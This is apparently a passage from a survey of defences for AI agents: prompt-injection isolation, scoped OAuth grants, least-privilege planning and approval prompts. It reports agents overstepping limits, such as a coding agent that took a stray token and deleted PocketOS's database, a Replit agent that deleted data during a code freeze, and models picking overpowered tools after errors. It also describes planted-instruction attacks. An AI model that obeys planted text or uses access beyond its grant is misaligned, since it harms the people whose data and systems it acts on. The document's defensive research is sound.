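When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. Before a tool call runs, ordinary software applies a policy that combines two basic rules. Consequential actions must rest on trusted data, and information may go only to its permitted readers. For a mail tool, the policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message body.

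### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in simulated applications and plants instructions in the data they read. Costa and colleagues ran its 97 user tasks with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either Fides or an ordinary agent with the same labels and checks.

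The checks therefore provided the security, and the variables and the quarantined model are there to let the agent finish more tasks with the checks in place. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Task suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
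| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Complete protection against these attacks lowered the average completion rate across the four suites from 84% to 50%. Some of the loss was intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. OpenAI's later model o1 raised Fides's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and today's much stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, though they still could not complete the tasks that the policy forbids.

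Newer tests show that CaMeL's policy checks still reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with 2026 models. With the checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest, which may be true for other tasks and policies but does not fit the banking results. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

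The reruns also show that much of the protection comes from fixing the plan in advance. Garby and colleagues paired each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so separating the two models was generally enough to defeat it. In the other 47, protection depended on the policy checks.

One of the 97 was an exception. The user's task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could turn the file's text into tool calls. With the checks off, two attack runs succeeded.

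Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tracking sometimes lost the labels on information and did not extend to the ordinary code around the interpreter. Their system, LLMbda, comes with machine-checked proofs that labels follow the data throughout a program. It also lets the planner explicitly accept a piece of untrusted data for a particular use. An agent built on LLMbda completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

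In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The CaMeL paper had already described this case and excluded it from the threats the system was meant to handle. Tracking can prevent the attack only if the system refuses the task, because the user has authorized whatever the file contains.

Passing work between agents creates another gap. If the reviewing agent in the report task treats everything the assistant sends as instructions, it may be steered by a planted sentence that the assistant safely handled as data. Zhou and Zhang describe an extension, multi-CaMeL, that sends trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels so that the receiving planner never reads the data as instructions.

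### Who writes the rules and labels the sources

These systems may only move the problem, because someone still has to write the policies and decide which sources to trust. When testing Fides, for example, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company setting up an agent doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. The perfect score therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that companies would label the fields correctly. The proofs for LLMbda similarly hold only if its developers label the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

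Even so, labelling sources is easier than having a model judge every sentence from them. One decision about incoming mail covers every future message, and Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all four suites. Existing records can supply some labels. For example, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients. A company can also review and correct labels before the agent runs. If the company is unsure about a source, it can mark that source as untrusted, though the agent will then fail at some legitimate tasks.

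This reply works less well for distinguishing evidence from authority. If the company labels its directory as trusted, the planner reads the entries directly, and an instruction in an entry to send Bob a copy counts as trusted too. Labelling the directory as untrusted may stop the assistant from using Alice's address. To accept the address and refuse Bob, the policy has to let the directory identify the partner contact but not add a recipient. The software can enforce this policy only if the grant limits the report to one recipient, which a scope such as "send mail" does not do.

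## What a grant of authority has to specify

An unrestricted permission to send mail lets an assistant write to anyone about anything until the permission expires. The employee in the report task only wanted the assistant to send one reviewed summary, S, to Alice once. A scope that limits the assistant to this has to specify eight things.

| Field | In the report task | A failure when the scope omits it |
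|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read records, send mail | The assistant deletes a record |
| Object | The approved records and S | It reads the payroll file, which the employee may also open |
| Arguments | The link to the draft opens only for the reviewer | It creates a link that anyone can open |
| Recipient | Alice | It copies in Bob |
| Amount | One message | It sends forty copies after a series of timeouts |
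| Time | Until S has gone out | A leftover token still opens the records next month |
| Purpose | Preparing S for Alice's firm | It reuses the records to build a sales list |
| Passing on | The reviewing agent may read the draft and nothing more | The reviewing agent inherits the permission to send mail |

Objects, recipients and amounts usually reach a service as arguments too, but they have their own rows because so many harms depend on them. Surapani and colleagues call a structured record of such limits an authorization envelope. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope by resources, types of action and classes of data, and adds a list of actions that the agent may not combine. For instance, a company might let an assistant read salary records or send mail outside the firm, but not both in one task.

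Scopes often leave out the object because a service's permissions tend to cover a whole account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which requires two read-only tools. GitHub's older type of access token, with its "repo" scope, gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. The paper cites a report of an agent that followed an instruction planted in a public repository, read its user's private repositories and published them. A read-only token for that public repository would have prevented this.

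A grant of authority has to set limits for the specific task, even when the agent already has a general limit. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that caps every payment at $500. If a user tells the agent to pay $100, a payment of $499 is within the cap but exceeds what the user authorized.

Time limits can depend on events as well as the clock. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. If the freeze had also suspended the agent's permission to change the database, the deletion would have failed. Surapani and colleagues point out that an expiry time is a poor substitute for the end of a task. A token may outlive the task, or expire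 halfway through and force a new authorization.

Purpose is the hardest field to enforce, because the records system cannot distinguish reading a record for a report from reading it for a sales list. If the system relies only on the agent's stated purpose, an agent manipulated by planted text can state a false but acceptable one. Recording the purpose still helps people choose the other limits and judge afterwards whether the agent respected them.

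### What common credentials can hold

A broad API key specifies almost none of these fields, and whoever holds it can do whatever the account allows. An OAuth scope string is more specific because it names an operation and sometimes a class of objects, and the token around it adds an audience and an expiry time. Surapani and colleagues give the example of the scope "files.read", which does not identify the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the purpose or the number of uses, and does not lapse when the task is done. A "send mail" scope has the same gaps.

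Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, set out a standard way to fill them, also known as RFC 9396. A program asks the authorization server for a structured object instead of a short string. The object can express a request such as paying 45 euros to a particular merchant. For the report task it might look like this, with made-up values:

```
{
  "type": "outgoing_report",
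  "actions": ["send"],
  "locations": ["mail-service"],
  "identifier": "summary-S-reviewed",
  "recipient": "alice",
  "max_messages": 1,
  "purpose": "partner-report"
}
```

The "type" line determines which other fields may appear. The standard supplies five common fields. Three appear here ("actions", "locations" and "identifier"), and the other two describe kinds of data and levels of privilege. The standard has no common field for a recipient, an amount or a purpose, so the designers of the mail service would have to define the last three lines and write the code that enforces them. The assistant's developers could not add a "recipient" line on their own, because an authorization server must refuse an object with unrecognized fields.

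Structured objects can also grant more than their writer intended. If one object lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", it grants all four combinations. A user who wants a program to read contacts and write photos, but never to write contacts, needs two objects.

### Limits lost between the policy and the credential

Suppose the employee approves a policy that permits sending S to Alice, and the company's software records both limits correctly. The software then obtains a credential from a mail service whose only scope is "send mail". The credential includes neither limit, so the mail service would validate it correctly and still deliver S to Bob or the payroll file to Alice.

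Zhou and Zhang, from whom the example comes, state the condition that a faithful translation has to meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the approved policy, which permits sending S to Alice.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that put the policy into practice. Here it consists of the token with its "send mail" scope and the mail service's check of that token.
- E(M(P)) is the set of effects that these controls allow, which includes every message the mail service would accept with the token.
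- α translates those effects into the terms of the policy. The mail service handles addresses and attachments, while the policy refers to people and documents, so α turns "this file to this address" into "S to Alice".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.
- The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left must also be in the set on the right.

In the example, the two sets are:

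⟦P⟧ = {(send, S, Alice)}

α(E(M(P))) = {(send, d, r) for every document d the assistant can attach and every recipient r}

The condition fails because the effect (send, S, Bob) is in the lower set but not in the upper one. The fault is in M, the step that turned a policy specifying a document and a recipient into a credential that specifies neither.

The condition concerns what the controls allow, so it fails even if the assistant writes only to Alice. A mail service that refused every message would satisfy the condition, so a company has to test separately whether its agents can still finish their work.

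The result is only as reliable as the translation α. If Alice's address were a mailing list, the check would pass and strangers would receive S. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool should come with an "effect contract", a description of what the tool can read, send and change, and who receives the data. Somebody has to keep that description current, because a tool can start forwarding data to an outside company without changing its name or arguments.

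The limits can be enforced outside the credential, because M(P) includes every enforcement rule. The company could place a small program between the assistant and the mail service, give that program the token, and have it pass on only S and only to Alice. The only allowed effect would then be sending S to Alice, although the token would be as broad as before. This works only if the assistant cannot get the token itself. If it can read a file that contains a copy, the allowed effects again include everything the token permits.

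### The deletion at PocketOS

A stray copy of a broad token made the deletion at PocketOS possible. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. Crane, the company's founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. The agent, stuck on its staging task, took the token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API. Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known this.

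Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Railway disagree about how bad the loss was. Crane's post treats the recent backups as destroyed. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" in the customer's interface. The recovery supports Railway's account, but Crane could hardly have known this at the time. Crane says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible.

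The data was apparently recovered in full, and the two sides later agreed on a much shorter recovery time. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper counts the half hour from when he connected with Crane. But Crane's original post describes alerting Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply, so it is unclear when the half hour began. Leib places the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces Crane's announcement dated Monday.

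The disagreement about the token matters most for scopes. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, whereas Abdelwahab says a suitable narrower token existed. Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token that a customer can create in the dashboard, covering the whole account, a single workspace, or a single environment within a project. Crane was therefore wrong about environments and resources. But Abdelwahab is at best half right, because all three kinds limit where a token works and the documentation describes none that covers only domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, the narrowest suitable token would still have covered the production environment.

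Railway had already described this problem in January, when it launched an OAuth login for outside applications. It wrote that users of those applications previously had to create a token with the right scope and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions" (Railway, 2026).

Before the incident, Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours. On 1 May, it announced that it had extended the delay to deletions made through its programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). In a statement to ABC News, Cooper attributed the loss to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token and to an older route into the system that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab also promised to make it clearer to customers what each token they create can do.

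### Whether a valid credential makes an action authorized

"Authorized" can mean that the service allowed the request, or that the person whose authority the agent used had granted the action. After an incident like this, an operator may reason that the action was authorized because the credential was valid. That is true in the first sense, since Railway's service allowed the request, but a valid credential does not establish that the person had granted the action.

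In the report task, a message to Bob would pass the mail service's check, but anyone could confirm from the recorded policy that the employee's grant allowed messages only to Alice.

The PocketOS case is a more serious failure because there was no written policy. The people who created the token meant it to be used only for domains, but they never wrote that restriction down. The agent then found the token without anyone giving it access. Zhou and Zhang's condition could not have flagged the deletion, since it compares the controls with an approved policy and there was none. PocketOS first needed to write a policy, unlike the company in the report task, which needs to carry its existing policy through to the mail service.

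A valid token does not show that the customer authorised the action. A thief has no authority to spend money with a stolen card, even if the bank followed every rule in accepting it. When deciding who should bear the loss, however, there is a good argument for treating the customer as having agreed to whatever the token allows, at least where the customer could see how much it allowed and could have chosen a narrower one. The customer chooses the token, the service cannot know what its customers intend, and a service that questioned every valid request would be useless for automation.

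### The case for coarse scopes

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how often broad tokens let models act outside their task. Hagverdiyev planted malicious instructions in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and recorded the next request from each of five small models. He then submitted each request under both a broad token and scoped tokens, which listed the permitted actions and resources. The models made 2,054 requests outside the task. Of these, 1,649 succeeded with the broad token, or between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. None succeeded with the scoped tokens, under which the service still accepted every request that the task permitted.

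The zero follows almost directly from the design, since the service refuses any request that is not on its list. How much harm the broad token allowed and how little the narrow ones interfered are more informative results. But the models did not always continue safely after a refusal. The weakest, Mistral 7B, continued safely in only about 54% of cases. Hagverdiyev also supplied the correct scope for every task in advance, and critics of fine-grained scopes doubt that anyone can do this in practice.

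The first objection to fine scopes is that they are hard to write. Every task needs a different one, and some limits depend on values that nobody knows beforehand. Sharma and colleagues give the example of paying a quarter of one's Citi balance from a Chase account, an amount that no fixed scope can contain. Existing practice suggests that people rarely make the effort. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

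Software may be able to write much of a grant of authority. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent running a specially trained model divides a land-boundary dispute among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. It gives each helper fewer tools and files than the untrained model does, and the helpers still finish the job. This is a single case study, and the model that writes the permissions could make mistakes.

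In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, each service works out what the user's request authorizes. For example, if a user asks an agent to make a Chase payment equal to a quarter of their Citi balance, a language model at Chase translates the request into a formula for the amount. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and refers one of $101 to the user. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls with altered values, substituted tools or skipped conditions. It assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the service's model translates it correctly. Each service also has to receive the wording of the task, so a mail provider might learn what an employee's report is for.

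Critics also argue that people will not understand detailed permissions. According to Sharma and colleagues, users who face a stream of low-level requests switch on automatic approval. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts, though that figure does not show how many they should have refused. The objection has force against long lists of tool calls, but a narrow permission can be easier to understand than a broad one, such as the one PocketOS misjudged. "Pay 45 euros to Merchant A" is clearer than "make payments", and a user who approves "repo" may not realise that it covers about 40 tools.

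The best argument for coarse scopes is that services have to define, explain and enforce each finer permission, which takes work. DigitalOcean (2024), a cloud company, offered tokens with only two settings, read everything or read and write everything, until it introduced finer permissions that April. Cloudflare (2026), which runs internet infrastructure, added three permissions for one of its products in January, including one for ending users' sessions without wider control of the organisation's settings.

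A service that adopts RFC 9396 still has to define its types of object, decide how to present them to users, and program its systems to apply them. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to tell whether one object grants more than another, because each service gives the fields its own meaning. Zehavi (2026) adds that the standard does not let a program look up what a service's objects should contain, so developers have to agree on this separately. Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a remedy.

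When a narrow scope lacks a permission the job needs, users may fall back on a broad one. In *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked whether a token for a single environment could change certain service settings. Another user replied that it could not, and that the narrowest token that would work covered the whole workspace. Railway tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

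These difficulties justify coarse limits on some fields, but not leaving every field open. An assistant that reads public documents can have a broad permission at little risk. Deleting, paying and sending should have finer permissions. The most useful additions are often simple. Railway could have stopped the PocketOS deletion by making deletion a separate permission, which requires neither a language model nor a new standard. A list of allowed recipients would keep S from reaching Bob. Services can also make coarse permissions less dangerous by letting customers undo what an agent does, as Railway now does for deleted volumes. This does not work for mail, because nobody can take back a report once Bob has read it.

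## How much authority a task needs when the plan is unknown

Hagverdiyev's scoped tokens blocked every request outside the task because he knew beforehand which actions and resources each task required. An agent's operator usually doesn't know this, because the agent works out its plan as it goes and different plans can need different permissions.

### Choosing among plans

In the report task, the assistant could analyse the approved records locally, or fetch a broader dataset and upload it to the hosted analysis service. Zhou and Zhang suppose that both plans would produce a report as accurate and complete as the employee wants, but the two plans need different permissions.

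| Permission | Local plan | Hosted plan | Within the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the rest of the dataset | No | Yes | No |
| Send data to the analysis service | No | Yes | No |
| Show the draft to the reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the reviewed summary to Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhou and Zhang describe planning as a search for a plan π that meets this condition:

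π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

- g is the goal, here the report.
- Π_q(g) is the set of candidate plans that achieve the goal to a quality of at least q.
- A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires.
- G is the set of permissions available under the current grant.

The local plan meets the condition. The hosted plan fails it because two of its permissions lie outside G.

A more common approach is to take the agent's plan as fixed and remove any permission the plan doesn't use. This removes nothing from the hosted plan, because it uses all five permissions. The assistant would then ask the employee to allow the upload, and the employee might reasonably conclude that the report required it. So even a method that removes every unused permission can grant more than the task needs.

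Someone still has to set the standard q, and a lower standard may admit a plan that needs less access. Two adequate plans may also be impossible to rank, for instance if one opens sensitive files inside the company and the other sends less sensitive data to an outsider. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans with their trade-offs. If no adequate plan fits the grant, the system can propose a specific extension, offer a more modest result or ask the user to clarify the task.

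The assistant may also have to inspect the records before it can tell whether the local plan would work, so Zhou and Zhang propose authorizing a limited exploration first. The employee might let the assistant see how many records there are and what fields they contain, but withhold the contents until it has a plan.

### How agents choose between tools

If agents reliably chose the least powerful adequate tool, a broad grant would do less harm. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools that can complete it, three standard ones and three with more authority than the task needs. In one task, the agent must change an employee's manager. The standard tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while one of the more powerful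 tools writes directly to the employee database. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.

Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the standard ones. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The agent in the PocketOS case also turned to a broader credential after it hit an obstacle.

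The problem persists in newer models. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, which showed substantial over-privilege among ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A likely reason is that changing an employee's manager is a legitimate request, and refusal training doesn't teach a model which tool to use for it. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%, which is still too high for an operator to rely on the model's choices alone.

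### Rules checked at each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a policy between the agent and its tools. The policy is a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule permits. A language model writes the policy and revises it as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email:

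1. Before the agent reads anything, the model writes a policy from the user's request. It permits only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Because these widen the policy, they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts messages to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once.
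4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the instruction also misleads the model into proposing such a rule, the proposal needs approval.

A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, determines whether a change narrows the policy. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

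A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore stay the same or shrink, but never grow.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another test with planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent. One of the comparison defences chose a set of tools for each task but ignored their arguments. It blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through.

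These results show less about the solver than they seem to. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every proposal to widen a policy, so the rule about widening blocked nothing and the protection came from the policies the model wrote. Even the first policy, left unchanged, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Human review reduced it to zero, but the experiment assumed a reviewer who would reject any malicious address. The AgentDojo tests also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, so they show little about how tightly Progent limits what an agent reads.

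### Permissions computed for a proposed plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the permissions a plan needs instead of asking a model to write them. The agent submits the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them and asks the user to approve any new ones. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

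The calculation isn't trivial, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorize 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope chooses the scopes that minimise

Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call. Here x_v is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it does not, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v permits. Suppose a mail service has a reading scope with 20 operations, a sending scope with 2, and a full-control scope with 60. For a plan that reads and sends mail, the first two scopes cost 22 together, so MiniScope would choose them over full control.

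Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real services and had both MiniScope and language models choose the scopes. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer for 70% to 83% of requests, and the open models for 20% to 34%. Because MiniScope's answer was the standard, the comparison could not show a model doing better than MiniScope. The study's check of real products is more informative. It found six connectors between ChatGPT or Claude and other services that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading mail, but its permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and the extra ones included changing and deleting mail. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the time a task took.

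Counting operations is a crude measure of risk. A scope that permits one deletion gets a lower risk score than one that permits ten kinds of reading, although developers can substitute their own scores. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best set of permissions is unique. Two sufficient sets may each contain a permission the other lacks, so the choice between them depends on how risk is scored.

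MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. If the assistant submitted the hosted plan, MiniScope would work out exactly which scopes the upload required, without checking whether the local plan could avoid the upload.

### Showing the planner what permissions cost

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed letting an agent see, while it plans, how much of a budget each extra permission would use. Under their scheme, elastic least privilege, the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Borrowed permissions expire, and the agent can return them early. The budget refills over time. However much of it remains, a ceiling forbids certain combinations, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel in the same session.

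The budget falls each minute by

s · Σ h · w

where the sum covers every permission the agent has borrowed. The weight w could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, from 1.5 with one of the three elements present to 3 with two. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests.

Suppose a coding assistant has to fix a failing build in a public repository. The session already includes untrusted input, because strangers can post there, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the repository adds an outside channel, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 units over 20 minutes. If the assistant instead reads first, borrows write access only when it has a fix, and returns both permissions afterwards, it uses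 93 units and can write for only six minutes.

These figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. In the same simulation, an agent follows a planted instruction to collect and publish private code. The ceiling prevents publication, but the agent still gains access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget runs out, which is long enough to read a great deal. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the budget limits exposure, not harm, and they would use the ceiling to block irreversible actions or require approval for each use.

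The scheme depends partly on whether agents respond to the costs they see. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by running eight models on ToolPrivBench. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description, and separately instructed agents to use the least powerful tool and retry it after an error. The agents could ignore both the labels and the instruction. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the five larger models completed without a powerful tool.

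| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The labels alone looked more effective on the benchmark's usual measure, which counts the use of a powerful tool only if the agent has not yet tried every standard one. With the labels, Qwen3.5-397B's rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels giving each tool's response time produced no such improvement in any model, so the information about privilege made a difference. But in most of the additional cases counted as improvements, Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool after trying all three standard tools once, when a second attempt at a standard tool would have worked.

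Claude's low scores reflect caution. It typically tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, and the benchmark counts that as an unfinished task.

The experiment supports adding labels to an instruction as an easy step for some models, but Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues do not regard labels as a substitute for enforcement. The experiment tested neither an enforced budget nor a choice between whole plans, so it is still unknown whether visible costs would lead an assistant to prefer the local plan to the hosted one.

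### Who may widen the policy

There is a good case for letting a model write the first policy, because this saves people from writing narrow permissions for every task and the model can work from the user's own words before it reads any untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes the same approach with coding agents. A model predicts the authority the task will need before it reads the repository's text or any tool output, and the harness turns this prediction into a ceiling for the whole task. Progent's results with an unchanged first policy suggest that this approach can stop most attacks.

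The case against letting a model write the policy is that the policy can be too broad without anyone noticing, because the agent works smoothly. In the MiniScope tests, models often chose broader scopes than a plan required, especially when the plan involved several services. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may also lead a system to derive more authority than the user intended. The risk grows once the agent starts work, because a model that revises the policy has to read the same untrusted content as the agent.

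Zhou and Zhang's distinction between supplying evidence and changing the grant also applies to the model. The model can propose the hosted service and explain its advantages, but only a source with the authority to enlarge the grant can authorize the upload.

The authorized source can approve loans of authority in advance. Under elastic least privilege, an owner who sets an envelope has already agreed to any loan within it that the budget and ceiling allow. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) similarly lets an agent's authority shrink and grow during a task, but never beyond a ceiling the principal has declared.

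A solver can enforce part of this rule by checking whether a new policy permits more than the old one, but it cannot determine whether someone has already authorized the difference. In the Progent example, the user asked the agent to do whatever was on the to-do list, which arguably covered the Slack message, but Progent still treats the new rule as a widening. The solver also does not help when the first policy is too broad, because that policy can stay in place without ever being widened.

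*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for authorization decisions, supports using software outside the model to enforce every refusal that a program can check, and using training to reduce the model's failures on authorized requests.

### Approval as the fallback

If no adequate plan fits the grant and nobody has authorized a wider one in advance, the system has to ask a person. The prompt "Allow the assistant to use the analysis tool?" gives the employee little information for that decision. Zhou and Zhang recommend that a prompt explain what further access approval would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. For the hosted plan, the prompt should therefore state that the full dataset would go to a named outside company, that the grant covers only the approved records, and that the assistant could do the analysis locally.

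Parkinson and colleagues would build the prompt from facts held by the system that issues permissions, such as the task and the exact permissions requested. They would not use the agent's own explanation, because a planted instruction may have shaped it.

Approval rates, such as the 93% Anthropic reported for its coding agent, are weak evidence of how carefully people read prompts. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests and a person who never read the prompts would approve 100%. The share of harmful requests that people refuse would be more useful, but Parkinson and colleagues leave measuring it to future user studies.

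There is better evidence that systems can ask less often. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, although this does not show how many prompts a user would see in a day. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, without real users, and found that simulated users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A language model playing a security-conscious user faced a quarter as many prompts as when the system asked about each operation separately. The simulated user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts, but only because the agent had gained permanent permissions.

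Another way to reduce prompts is to have a model check each action. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* reports that Anthropic's classifier reduced manual prompts but missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes an earlier stress test in which one product's automatic mode approved most out-of-scope actions. As its title indicates, checking improves when the model receives an explicit statement of what the agent may do. Without one, the model has to infer the limits of the grant, as a person does with a vague prompt.

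An employee who is asked for approval frequently may also no longer be consenting to each action, even though they have the authority to approve it and the system may treat every click as permission. Consent to an action requires some understanding of it and a realistic chance to refuse. A prompt that names a tool but not the data or the recipient doesn't give the employee that understanding, and refusing is less realistic if it means abandoning an hour of work each time.

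People who approve every request may have decided to trust the agent, as a client may sign whatever an accountant prepares. This can be reasonable, but they are consenting to a general arrangement, and fifty recorded approvals make it look like fifty separate judgements. A standing grant would record that decision more accurately, and it could still exclude the actions the employee cares about most. If the assistant could read and analyse the approved records without asking, its request to upload the full dataset might be the only prompt that day, and the employee would be more likely to read it.

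## Passing authority on, sharing limits and taking it back

In the report task, the assistant has to give the draft to a second agent for review. If it also shares its own credential, the reviewing agent can do everything the assistant can, including sending mail. Surapani and colleagues describe how such a handoff can go wrong. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains text asking for a payment. The assistant passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only limit, and the payment goes through because the finance agent has a valid credential.

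### Narrowing a token

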